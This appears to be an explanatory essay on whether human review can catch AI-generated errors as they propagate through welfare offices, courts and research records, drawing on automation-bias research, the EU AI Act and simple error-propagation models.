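# Can human oversight correct AI errors that spread through public institutions?

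## What human oversight is and how an AI error can spread

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which people can inspect, change or stop what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and schools now use AI systems to draft documents, score applications and answer questions, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the result. The European Union has written such checks into law. Whether these checks work depends on how many errors the person catches and what happens to the errors that get through, because other officials and computer systems then use the records that contain them.

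Oversight takes three forms, which differ in when a person steps in. With approval, no output takes effect until someone accepts it, as when a caseworker reads a drafted letter before sending it. With monitoring, the system acts by itself while an operator watches and can interrupt it. With review after the fact, an auditor, a supervisor or an appeal body looks at outputs already in use, often only a sample or those that drew complaints. A reviewer is the person who checks an individual output before or shortly after its use, so an auditor who samples last year's decisions exercises oversight without being a reviewer. Approval covers every output but usually allows little time for each. An operator monitoring a system can notice that it has begun to reject everyone but is unlikely to notice one plausible wrong sentence. Review after the fact can be thorough, but others may already have acted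 on the output.

### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when available evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist for an engine fire recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this. Three quarters of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a plane on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude and the pilot does nothing because no alert sounds, although the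 altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan.

The same Delft University of Technology researchers distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak kind, a person never consults the contrary evidence, like a pilot who does not look at the altimeter. In the strong kind, the person considers the evidence but follows the system anyway, like a pilot who reads the altimeter, sees the discrepancy and still believes the autopilot. The researchers attribute the weak kind to saving effort, since accepting an output is easier than checking it, and the strong kind to overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's performance warrants. If they are right, the remedies should differ. Showing a reviewer the source document may help someone who would not otherwise have looked at it, but should help much less if the reviewer looks and still defers to the system.

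Both kinds of automation bias require contrary evidence that the person could actually have used. Jovchevski and colleagues define this as information that someone with the expertise of the role could, with proper effort, recognise as contradictory. Evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of time to reach does not count. Suppose a caseworker in a public office has four minutes to approve a note, and the only evidence against it is in an hour of audio. Her mistake is then not automation bias, and whoever set the schedule is more responsible for it than she is. Fear of the consequences can also lead people to defer to a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk.

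Complacency is harder to separate from automation bias. Researchers usually define it as a drop in how well people detect a system's malfunctions, compared with when they do the task by hand. It describes poor monitoring over a period of work, whereas automation bias describes how someone responds to a particular output, or to the absence of one, when contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that weak automation bias and complacency overlap, and in practice the same lapse in attention could count as either.

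Trust in a system is reasonable, or well calibrated, when a person's reliance on it matches what it can do. Deferring to a system that reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot easily verify may be rational. This leads to an objection to strong automation bias, which is that an expert who abandons a correct judgment for the machine's wrong one may have had little confidence in that judgment and deferred sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on the system's performance, not the user's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to a high-risk score despite knowing that the scoring system's data underrepresent people with irregular earnings like this applicant's. The officer's low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the score in this case.

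The reply works for the loan officer, but it is weaker for a reviewer who has no such specific reason and whose system is right more often than she is. She will sometimes defer wrongly even though she is following a good policy. A single bad approval therefore cannot show whether the reviewer was biased. That takes a series of cases, including those in which deferring was correct. People also make the opposite error and reject good automated advice after seeing a system fail, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

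### How one wrong line spreads

Social infrastructure means the shared records and institutions that others build on, such as case files, court rulings, registers, the research literature, encyclopedias and search engines. An error in any of these can become a compounding error, meaning that someone reuses it in later decisions or records and so produces further errors.

A caseworker at a welfare office visits Mr Hale, a retired man who needs help at home, and records the conversation. He mentions that his daughter stayed with him in March, after his operation. A language model, a program that generates text, drafts the case note from the recording and includes the line "Daughter lives with him." The caseworker skims the note, which is fluent and otherwise accurate, and approves it without replaying that part of the recording. Approving the false line is an error of commission and, if she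 had time to check it, also an example of weak automation bias.

The office's software copies the line into Mr Hale's file, where it becomes a form entry listing two adults in the household. The entry has no link to the recording and no label showing that a model wrote it. In June an official at the housing agency opens the file to set his rent support. Under its rules, the agency expects a second adult to contribute to the rent, so the official cuts the payment. The official has applied the right rule, calculated the payment correctly and used the file the agency is supposed to use.

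The following spring, the welfare office reassesses Mr Hale's care. A new caseworker questions the household entry, looks for confirmation, and finds the housing agency's decision, which treats the daughter as a resident. Since two agencies seem to agree, she cuts his hours of home help, reasoning that his daughter can assist him, and cites the housing decision as the record.

One wrong sentence has now produced a wrong payment and a wrong care plan, and correcting any one of the three documents leaves the other two unchanged. The second caseworker checked more than the first, but the document she consulted was based on the one she doubted, so checking made her more confident of something false. An auditor who compared the housing decision with the file would have found that they matched perfectly. Only the recording, or Mr Hale himself, could have exposed the error. Correlated errors, which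 several systems or reviewers make on the same cases, are hard to catch for a similar reason, since comparing the answers does not reveal the mistake.

Mr Hale does have a reason to complain once his payment falls. Whether his complaint would lead the agencies to correct all three documents depends on whether they have a self-correcting mechanism, which is an institution's standing arrangement for finding and correcting its own errors.

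The number of such lines that enter the files depends on prevalence and the detection rate. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they notice and correct. If a model drafts 10,000 notes a year, 2% of them contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those, then 200 notes are wrong and 80 go uncorrected. Raising the detection rate to 80% would reduce that to 40. Halving the model's errors would have the same effect, provided the reviewers stayed equally alert.

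### How often current models guess

Even the strongest AI models still make errors. Some of the best public evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-answer questions by the independent firm Artificial Analysis (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the "hallucination rate" of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models at maximum effort. The firm scores accuracy separately, and in November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on that measure, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

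A rate of 51% does not mean that 51% of the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the measure as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions),

where an abstention is a question that the model declines to answer. Correct answers do not enter the calculation. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in early September 2026 was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Take a hypothetical model with that accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50%. It would answer 2,010 of the 3,000 questions correctly, give wrong answers to 495 and decline the other 495, so 16.5% of all its responses would be wrong. A model can also score well by declining a great deal: the lowest rate on the September list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

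The rate can change quickly from one release to the next, as the fall from 92% to 51% shows. The test also doesn't show how common errors are in a welfare office, because it measures whether a model can supply facts, whereas the model in Mr Hale's case was given the facts in the recording and garbled them.

The form of the errors does carry over. When a model guesses wrong instead of saying that it does not know, it leaves no blank for the reviewer to notice. A familiar example is the fabricated citation, which has an author, a title and a date like any other reference but points to a source that does not exist. Reviewers also cannot assume that errors will cluster in the hard cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the February *International AI Safety Report*, called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they excelled at some difficult tasks and failed at simpler ones.

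### What the law expects of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, except when a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it with adequate safeguards, or the person consents. The restriction therefore doesn't apply when a human makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provision leaves unclear how much the human must do, and that an outsider can hardly prove that a human really decided.

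The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the gap somewhat. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the court considered whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even though the lender had the formal power to decide. Article 22 might still do little for Mr Hale, because an official took each decision about him and the model's contribution was a line in a note.

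The EU's AI Act addresses the quality of the check itself. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in education, employment, credit and public services. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must deliver them in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
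- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

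Laux and Ruschemeier believe the awareness duty is the first EU norm to explicitly mention a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much as it stands. The duty falls on providers, but automation bias also results from workload, training and working conditions, which are controlled by the deployer, the office that uses the system. Deployers must assign competent, trained people with authority and support, but that provision does not mention the bias. A provider may be tempted to meet its own duty with a warning notice. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because one decision is rarely enough to prove bias and because in some settings, such as courts, nothing outside the legal procedure determines what the correct outcome was. The duty also rests on an assumption that the Act does not defend, that a reviewer who knows about automation bias will catch more errors.

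None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU's member states approved a delay. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission explained that this timetable should allow technical standards to be ready before the rules start. Outside the EU, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

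Having a human reviewer can also exempt an AI system from stricter rules. Under the AI Act, providers can decide by their own assessment that some systems are not high-risk, for example where a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that Article 14, including its warning about automation bias, then no longer applies, even though a system that only supports a decision can still influence it.

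An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, imposes safeguards on "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticizes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applies this test. The memorandum presumes that several tools in the DHS inventory are high-impact, but DHS classifies them otherwise because its staff do not rely fully on the outputs. One is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS says the system merely signals the presence of an item it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where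 armed officers go.

Froude claims that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it, but the case doesn't require a claim that strong. Even an agent immune to influence could check only the alerts that arrive, so human review can't catch the people and vehicles that the tower fails to flag. High-impact status would also provide other ways to find mistakes, because the department would have to assess the system's impact, train its users and give affected people a chance to appeal, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

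## The argument that AI-shaped decisions lack a self-correcting mechanism

Several writers doubt that institutions relying on AI can still find and repair their own errors. Each supplies a different part of the case, which as a whole runs as follows:

1. AI outputs enter records that other people and systems treat as settled.
2. Reviewers miss a substantial share of the wrong outputs.
3. Many institutions use the same few models, so their errors agree.
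4. The signals that would expose an error, such as complaints, repeated studies and rival records, come late, never come, or are themselves the work of AI.
5. Corrections do not reach the copies.

Therefore, errors accumulate faster than anyone removes them.

This conclusion does not strictly follow from the five premises, because it is about speed and none of them is. A welfare office could satisfy all five and still find enough old mistakes each year for the total to level off. Formal models would be needed to work out when the total grows instead.

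People draw two other conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that no self-correcting mechanism exists. The weak conclusion is that one exists but acts too late to prevent the harm. If a court restores Mr Hale's rent support after two years, the ruling refutes the strong conclusion, at least for his case, but supports the weak one, because he has spent two years short of money. The weak conclusion could even be true of an office where errors don't accumulate, if each error lasts long enough to hurt someone.

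### What a self-correcting mechanism does

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), gives independent courts and peer-reviewed journals as examples of self-correcting mechanisms. He considers such mechanisms strong in scientific disciplines and weak in the Catholic Church. Weak mechanisms, he writes, sometimes lead to disasters such as the witch hunts of early modern Europe, while strong ones can destabilise an institution from within. He suggests that the Church may have lasted so long and spread so widely partly because its mechanisms are weak.

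If he is right about the Church, an institution can be wrong about important things for centuries and still prosper. That would defeat one easy reply to the argument, that institutions which let errors pile up will lose out to those that don't. A welfare office faces even less competitive pressure, since its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

Harari also contrasts democracies, where information flows along many independent channels, with totalitarian systems, which try to concentrate it in one hub. This helps to explain why premise 3 matters. A court, a newspaper and a housing agency that all consult the same model still look like independent channels, but they may all make the same mistake when the model is wrong.

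### How an output becomes a settled record

In 1865 the German chemist Justus von Liebig launched a meat extract, relying on his theory that protein powers muscular work. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus tested the theory by climbing a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein. Their measurements suggested that the fuel was fats and carbohydrates. The extract still remained a commercial success, and the theory influenced research and diets for decades. Hu, who works on research integrity at the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, tells this story in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026). The story supports premise 5 better than premise 4, because contrary evidence arrived early and the people who had accepted the claim carried on as before.

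Hu argues that science corrects itself only if corrections keep pace with new errors. Errors used to spread slowly because reviews and textbooks took years to compile, but he thinks three forces have ended this protection. Researchers go on citing studies after journals retract them. Paper mills, businesses that mass-produce dubious research papers, turn out more than editors can catch. Language models then restate the claims, dropping some of the original uncertainty each time.

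The result is what Hu calls synthetic consensus, in which a claim seems credible because it keeps recurring and not because anyone has independently verified it. He gives three conditions:

- propagation without verification: people widely cite, summarise or reuse the claim without re-examining the evidence;
- cross-system embedding: it appears in several layers of the system, such as papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems;
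- recursive reinforcement: each reuse makes it look more legitimate, however weak the evidence.

Mr Hale's case resembles this on a small scale. The line about his daughter gained credibility once it appeared in two agencies' records, and no AI was needed after the first draft.

None of the three conditions concerns whether the claim is true. A correct claim that everybody repeats and nobody rechecks would also qualify, so counting such claims would not show how many are wrong. Hu seems aware of this. Replying to a reader, he cautioned that dissent is not science either, and that agreement and dissent both have to be tested by independent verification.

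His case for premise 5 rests on how retraction works. A journal attaches a notice to the original article, but citations to the article don't carry the notice, so a trial retracted in 2008 could still draw favourable citations eleven years later. Publishers also cannot control what a language model has already absorbed and restated. But people have built the records this way so far, and they could build them differently. Hu lists some existing tools, including Crossmark, which flags updates to an article, and the Retraction Watch database, though he says adoption is patchy. He wants a "propagation layer" that would carry corrections as far as the original claims spread, and discloses that he works on two initiatives of this kind. A welfare office could do something similar by linking each entry to its recording and logging every decision that used that entry.

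Premise 1 also depends on how quickly AI enters institutions' records. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are costly, because they must change their working practices and rules at the same time. That would leave time to build checks. The legal scholar Eldar Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), describes a faster route, in which lawyers, doctors and analysts use a consumer chatbot on their own initiative and paste the results into their work. AI text can therefore enter the files of an institution that has not formally adopted AI, and slow official adoption would do little to stop this.

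### Reviewers who miss errors and reviewers who add them

Haber supports premise 2 mainly with a psychological argument. Fluent, confident text encourages automation bias, and he thinks explanations may worsen it, since a reader who can follow the system's stated reasoning may feel that she has checked it. He also says that models make more errors as they improve. This now looks weak as a general claim, because the guessing rate of OpenAI's models on Artificial Analysis's test has fallen sharply.

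Reviewers can also introduce errors that compound. *Cascade!* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) discusses compound failures, in which several apparently trivial faults build into a serious one, in recommender systems, the software that selects posts, products or lessons for people to see. People often assess the quality of the data that such a system uses. If they misjudge the data, their misjudgment becomes part of the input, and the recommendations may look suitable at first while they gradually get worse.

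This position paper contains no new measurements. As evidence that oversight fails, Kennedy and colleagues cite a European Commission study in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions did so correctly only about half the time. They attribute the lapses mainly to people putting their organisation's goals ahead of the principles of responsible AI. The figure is therefore weak support for premise 2, which is about errors that reviewers fail to catch. It may point to a harder problem, though, because training reviewers to resist automation bias will not help much if they see the fault but do what they think their employer wants.

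### Errors that agree

Premise 3 is the centre of Haber's theory. He argues that human errors are scattered. One lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and someone nearby usually catches each mistake. But a language model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers at different firms, who then find that they agree. Haber calls the result the Invisible Ripple Effect, in which AI errors spread through professional networks and compound until nobody can distinguish them from legitimate knowledge.

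He distinguishes the ripple effect from an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because they can see what others have chosen. In the ripple effect, the false content misleads each professional directly, often before they hear anyone else's opinion. If so, asking people to decide before they see each other's answers, a natural remedy for a cascade, would not help, because their answers would still come from the same model.

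The most useful figures that Haber cites come from programming. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues checked the names of the packages, or ready-made components, recommended in 576,000 samples of code written by language models. Up to 21.7% of the names were fabricated, and 43% of the fabricated names came up consistently when the researchers repeated the query. The rest did not, even though the query was the same, and two lawyers working on different cases will rarely ask exactly the same question.

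Haber's other examples are less convincing on this point. Fifteen Gannett newspapers printed AI-written sports stories with template errors and placeholder text, and Houston's school district approved faulty AI-generated teaching materials for 130 schools. In both cases one supplier or office distributed a faulty product to many places, as could happen with a misprinted textbook. The Gannett errors were also easy to spot, and the company halted the stories after readers mocked them.

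That episode suggests a reply to premise 3. When many people receive the same error from a model, each of them has a chance to notice it, and it needs only one repair. If the model keeps confusing visitors with residents, its developer can fix that for every office at once, whereas an office whose twenty caseworkers each have their own bad habit must find and correct twenty habits.

However, the repair only changes future notes. Someone still has to identify the notes that the old version drafted, compare them with the recordings and reopen the decisions that relied on them. That requires a record of which version wrote which line, and Mr Hale's file doesn't even show that a model wrote any of it. The reply is also in tension with another objection to premise 3, that language models produce varied errors because their answers change with the wording of the question. More varied errors would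 weaken premise 3, but a single repair would then correct fewer of them.

### Who raises the alarm

One of Harari's main examples is Myanmar, where social media algorithms played a role in instigating ethnic violence in 2016–17. *AI futures* (2026) recounts his argument that many people raised the alarm when the Facebook and YouTube algorithms encouraged genocide, but the algorithms did not, and that a superintelligent AI would therefore not correct itself. Even if that inference is right, the example does not support the strong conclusion about institutions as a whole, because people outside the system noticed what was wrong and said so. Their warnings did not prevent the violence, which is what the weak conclusion predicts.

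*AI futures* also reports Harari's worry that computer systems do not account for their own influence. An algorithm that detects that outrage is popular will promote more of it, and people will respond to what they see. The new data then appear to confirm something about human nature. This is a clear case of premise 4, because the algorithm helped produce the data that should test it.

Kennedy and colleagues give two more examples. Teachers usually see what adaptive learning software has done only afterwards, through dashboards, summary reports or assessments, so a bad sequence of lessons may already have done harm by then. And a human rights review found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, proactively detected potentially violating posts at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew, probably because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Anyone who judged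 the situation by the number of flagged posts could have mistaken this difference between the tools for a difference between the speakers.

Similarly, AI can make complaints less useful for finding errors. An agency that receives thousands of complaints may use a language model to summarise them. Such models find common themes well but are worse at picking out rare or unexpected comments. A new kind of error is likely to show up first as a rare complaint, so the summary may leave it out.

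How bad this becomes depends on what remains outside the system. Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* warns that there would be no correction if AI superseded all other sources of information. The warning depends mostly on that condition, and other sources still exist. Courts can order an agency to produce the recording, reporters can interview claimants, and auditors can visit the office. Rival agencies also have reasons to look for errors. If the US Air Force proposes an aircraft it doesn't need, the Navy, which also flies planes, has the expertise to notice and an incentive to tell its friends in Congress.

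The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, would answer that AI damages these outside institutions too. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from each other. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains how. Expertise passes slowly from one generation of staff to the next, and handing mental work to a machine interrupts this. Institutions also need moments of reflection and conflict, when someone can object and the group can change course. Finally, people unused to the friction of dealing with others become less willing to accept institutional roles and rules. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* adds that, in the professors' view, most of this damage happens when AI is working as intended.

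The five premises treat the ability to correct errors as fixed, whereas Hartzog and Silbey claim that it shrinks as people use AI. A junior lawyer who has never had to read cases closely may become a judge who doesn't notice that a precedent looks odd. This mechanism is plausible but slow, and it is hard to separate from other causes. Horwitz points out that respect for institutional hierarchy was already declining before AI, which he sees as speeding up the decline.

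### How far the authors go

Hartzog and Silbey come closest to the strong conclusion, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their closing warning is conditional, however. They write that institutions will dissolve "without rules" to limit AI's spread, as quoted in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's summary of their article. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Marcus praises the article but would have put "Generative" in its title, because he thinks its strength is its criticism of current approaches, not of every possible AI.

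Haber argues that existing oversight cannot detect or prevent the contamination he describes. But he proposes a five-stage programme of prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience, which would be pointless if institutions could not repair anything. Harari says he wrote his book because informed choices can prevent the worst outcomes. Kennedy and colleagues say only that human oversight "may be" inadequate.

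Hu holds the weak conclusion. He learns from Liebig that science can take a long time to correct itself and that errors do harm in the meantime. In the discussion below his essay, he adds that self-correction that runs slower than the decisions it should inform is "not much of a safeguard". This seems to me the most defensible version of the argument, and it is still serious, because a correction that arrives after Mr Hale has lost his home help is worth having but comes too late to prevent that loss.

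### The comparison with human bureaucracies

Human institutions also make errors and copy them. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Liebig's theory also persisted after it was refuted, and computers played no part. Jotwell reports a related objection by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions. He argues that they describe universities and courts as these are supposed to work, when the fair comparison is with the flawed ones that exist. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI assistance may be no assistance.

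The comparison can change whether premise 2 seems right. In the earlier example, reviewers left 80 wrong notes among the 10,000 that a model drafted. If caseworkers had written the notes themselves, got 3% wrong and had nobody check them, the files would contain 300 wrong notes. The office using the model would then have more accurate records, even though its reviewers missed two in five errors. That office could still do more harm if most of the 80 wrong notes were about the same group, such as people whose relatives visit often, because those people might lose out at one agency after another.

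Haber responds to the comparison by arguing that AI errors are of a new kind. He searched US federal court opinions from 1980 to 2022 and found no case in which a judge had used the main rule against improper filings to sanction a lawyer for citing nonexistent decisions. Since 2023 there have been more than 75 documented cases of fabricated citations in federal courts. Ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain the change. But a fabricated citation is unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look it up, and the count includes only cases that somebody caught. The figures show that AI has brought a new error into the courts but, as Haber acknowledges, not how many such errors have gone unnoticed.

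Some social scientists instead treat AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, which let large numbers of people coordinate by reducing a complicated world to manageable summaries. Prices, census categories and entries in case files all leave things out. Nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago sorted grain into a few grades. This made trade easier, but it also let the owners of grain elevators profit by mixing just enough good grain into poorer grain to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers believed they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

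On this view, AI adds its own omissions to those that institutions already have. If a model and an office miss different things, each can expose the other's mistakes, but if they miss the same things, the mistakes become harder to find. The outcome would therefore vary from one office to another, which counts against the strong conclusion. Unusual cases remain a concern, however, because statistical models do well on average at the expense of rare situations, and may handle a rare situation without any indication that it is rare. A caseworker who meets a family that fits none of the categories can rethink what the rule is for, while an automated classifier will usually put the family in one of them.

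### Evidence that would settle the premises

To test premise 1, researchers could take a random sample of AI-drafted entries and count how many later decisions relied on each one and how often anyone went back to the source. If officials rarely reuse the entries, or routinely reopen the recording before they do, the premise is false for that office. To test premise 2, researchers could plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work and measure what share the reviewers catch. Running the same test on documents written by people would show whether AI text is harder to check.

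To test premise 3, researchers could give the same cases to several models and count how often they are wrong together. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, they mostly fail on the same cases, and researchers should also check whether they give the same wrong answer. Pairs of human caseworkers should be tested too, since people with the same training may also share mistakes.

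Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because a missing signal leaves nothing to count. Haber offers no method for detecting the ripple effect and warns that a lack of known cases does not prove there are none. That is fair, but on its own it would make his theory impossible to disprove. To test the premise, auditors could randomly select entries that nobody has complained about and compare them with the original recording, or ask the person concerned. If they find few errors, complaints and other signals are probably revealing most errors. The dates of any errors they do find would show how long each had lasted and whether it had already affected a decision.

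To test premise 5, researchers need to list errors that an institution has officially corrected and check the known copies after a month, a year and so on. If the copies change soon after the original, that would refute the premise. Only repeated audits of the same records can test the conclusion that errors accumulate, by showing whether the share of wrong entries rises from year to year.

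## Models of when errors die out and when they grow

Whether errors accumulate depends on how quickly people find them and how quickly others copy them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city's agencies use AI systems to produce 1,000,000 notes, scores and letters a year, and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers check a random 10% of the outputs and catch 60% of the errors they see. They see 2,000 of the 20,000 errors and catch 1,200, which leaves 18,800 in the records.

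More careful reviewers would not help much. Even if they caught every error they saw, 18,000 would still get through, because nobody looks at the other 900,000 outputs. Checking twice as many outputs with the same 60% detection rate would catch 2,400 errors, more than perfect reviewers could find in the original sample.

### Reuse and correction

Let k be the number of new records that officials base on each wrong record during one cycle, say a year. Let c be the probability that someone corrects such a copy before anyone relies on it in turn. If officials use each record for only one cycle and then consult newer ones, then

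errors next cycle = k(1 − c) × errors this cycle.

Errors shrink only when k(1 − c) is below 1. Epidemiologists apply the same test to an infection, which dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

If k = 1.5 and people correct 20% of the copies, the factor is 1.2, and the 18,800 errors become about 116,000 after ten years. If they correct 40%, the factor is 0.9 and about 6,600 remain. At this value of k, errors decline only if people correct more than a third of the copies. Better checking of the original outputs doesn't change that threshold. At a factor of 1.2, halving the initial errors delays the growth by less than four years. If the only check on the copies were the same 10% review, c would be 0.06, so errors would grow whenever k exceeded about 1.06.

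Errors still do damage before they die out. At a factor of 0.9, each original error leads to an average of nine further wrong records before the chain ends. Agencies also make new errors every year. At 18,800 new errors a year, the number in circulation would level off at 188,000 if the factor were 0.9, and would grow without limit if it were 1.2. Slow correction can therefore keep the total steady, but that total can be large.

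The assumption that records drop out of use after a year is optimistic. The entry about Mr Hale's daughter stayed in his file, where any official could use it again. If every wrong record remains available until somebody corrects it, and each one, old or new, has a probability c of correction each year, the factor becomes (1 + k)(1 − c). With k = 1.5, correcting 40% a year gives 1.5 instead of 0.9, and errors shrink only if people correct more than 60%. An expiry date on unverified entries could therefore make errors decline instead of grow.

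### AI systems and people who learn from each other

Copying can also run through the AI itself, when developers retrain a system on text that its earlier outputs have influenced. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop. They track "distortion", meaning how far people's beliefs or an AI system's outputs are from the truth, which they measure with a standard distance between probability distributions. In terms of averages, their two equations are:

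E′ = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αE + μ(1 − κ)Q]

Q′ = γQ + (1 − γ)E

- E is the average distortion among people and Q is the distortion in the AI's output. A prime marks the value in the next period.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- α is the factor by which people and platforms multiply errors when they pass them on, for example by repeating and resharing them.
- δ is the share of distortion that verification or forgetting removes each period.
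- κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out before it reaches people.
- γ is the weight of the AI's previous distortion when developers retrain it. The remaining weight, 1 − γ, goes to the public's current distortion.

Errors die out when

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

To see why, suppose the AI and the public start out equally distorted. Retraining then leaves the AI's distortion unchanged, and the public's distortion in the next period is its current value times the left-hand side. The retraining weight γ doesn't appear in the condition because it affects only how fast errors grow or shrink.

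Suppose people multiply errors by 1.3 (α = 1.3), get half their information from AI (μ = 0.5) and have no filter (κ = 0). If verification removes 20% of the distortion each period, the left-hand side is 0.8 × (0.65 + 0.5) = 0.92, so errors die out. If it removes only 10%, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, so errors grow unless a regulator filters out about 8% of the AI's distortion. With γ = 0.5, distortion shrinks by about 4% a period at the 20% verification rate and grows by about 2% at the 10% rate without a filter. These changes are slow enough that an observer might need many periods to tell whether errors were dying out or growing.

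### Whether more AI requires more filtering

Bos and Bosi conclude that the more people rely on AI, the more filtering is needed. Their claim covers only societies that would be stable without AI, where α(1 − δ) is below 1. They relate their results to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

The equations do not support the claim. In such a society, errors shrink when people pass them to each other. They also shrink when they pass through the AI, because the factor (1 − δ)(1 − κ) is below 1 even with no filter. A mixture of two numbers below 1 is also below 1, so errors die out at every level of AI use without any filtering. Bos and Bosi's formula for the required filtering does rise with μ, but it stays negative, which means none is required.

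If α(1 − δ) is above 1, the required filtering falls as AI use rises. With α = 1.3 and δ = 0.1, the required filtering is 33% when people get 30% of their information from AI, 8% when they get half from AI, and zero when they get more than about 63% from AI. When they get less than about 15% from AI, even a perfect filter fails, because people spread errors to each other faster than they remove them.

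This odd result comes from the second equation, which sets the AI's distortion to a weighted average of its own previous distortion and the public's. The AI's distortion can therefore never exceed the larger of the two. People multiply errors by α, so every conversation that AI replaces removes some amplification. The equation also leaves out the AI's own new errors, such as fabricated citations.

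The claim holds again with a small change to the model, in which retraining multiplies the public's distortion by 1.5, perhaps because the AI restates uncertain claims as certain ones. With α = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, a society would be stable without AI, but with AI it would need to filter about 7% of the AI's distortion when μ is 0.5 and about 14% when μ is 0.8. The policy conclusion therefore depends on whether AI systems amplify the errors they absorb, which needs to be measured.

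Bos and Bosi also offer an extension that could rescue their claim, in which people choose how much effort to spend on verification. They verify less when AI content is more common or more distorted, because checking becomes harder or less rewarding. In the stable example (α = 1.3, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2), if AI use rises to 70% and verification falls to 5% as a result, the left-hand side of the condition rises from 0.92 to about 1.04 and errors start to grow.

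They also consider an AI that developers never retrain on public data and whose distortion stays constant. With α = 1.3 and μ = 0.5, the public's distortion settles at about 83% of the AI's if verification removes 20%, and at about 108% if it removes 10%. Weaker verification increases the public's distortion but doesn't make it grow without limit. This version is probably the better guide for a welfare office whose AI supplier doesn't train on the office's case files.

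When people mostly talk to others like themselves, local errors take longer to fade, though the threshold stays the same. If a small core of sources gets most of the attention, errors that start there have the most influence, so a regulator with a limited budget should filter the core first. A shared register that every agency consults would be part of such a core.

### Fast retraining and shared systems

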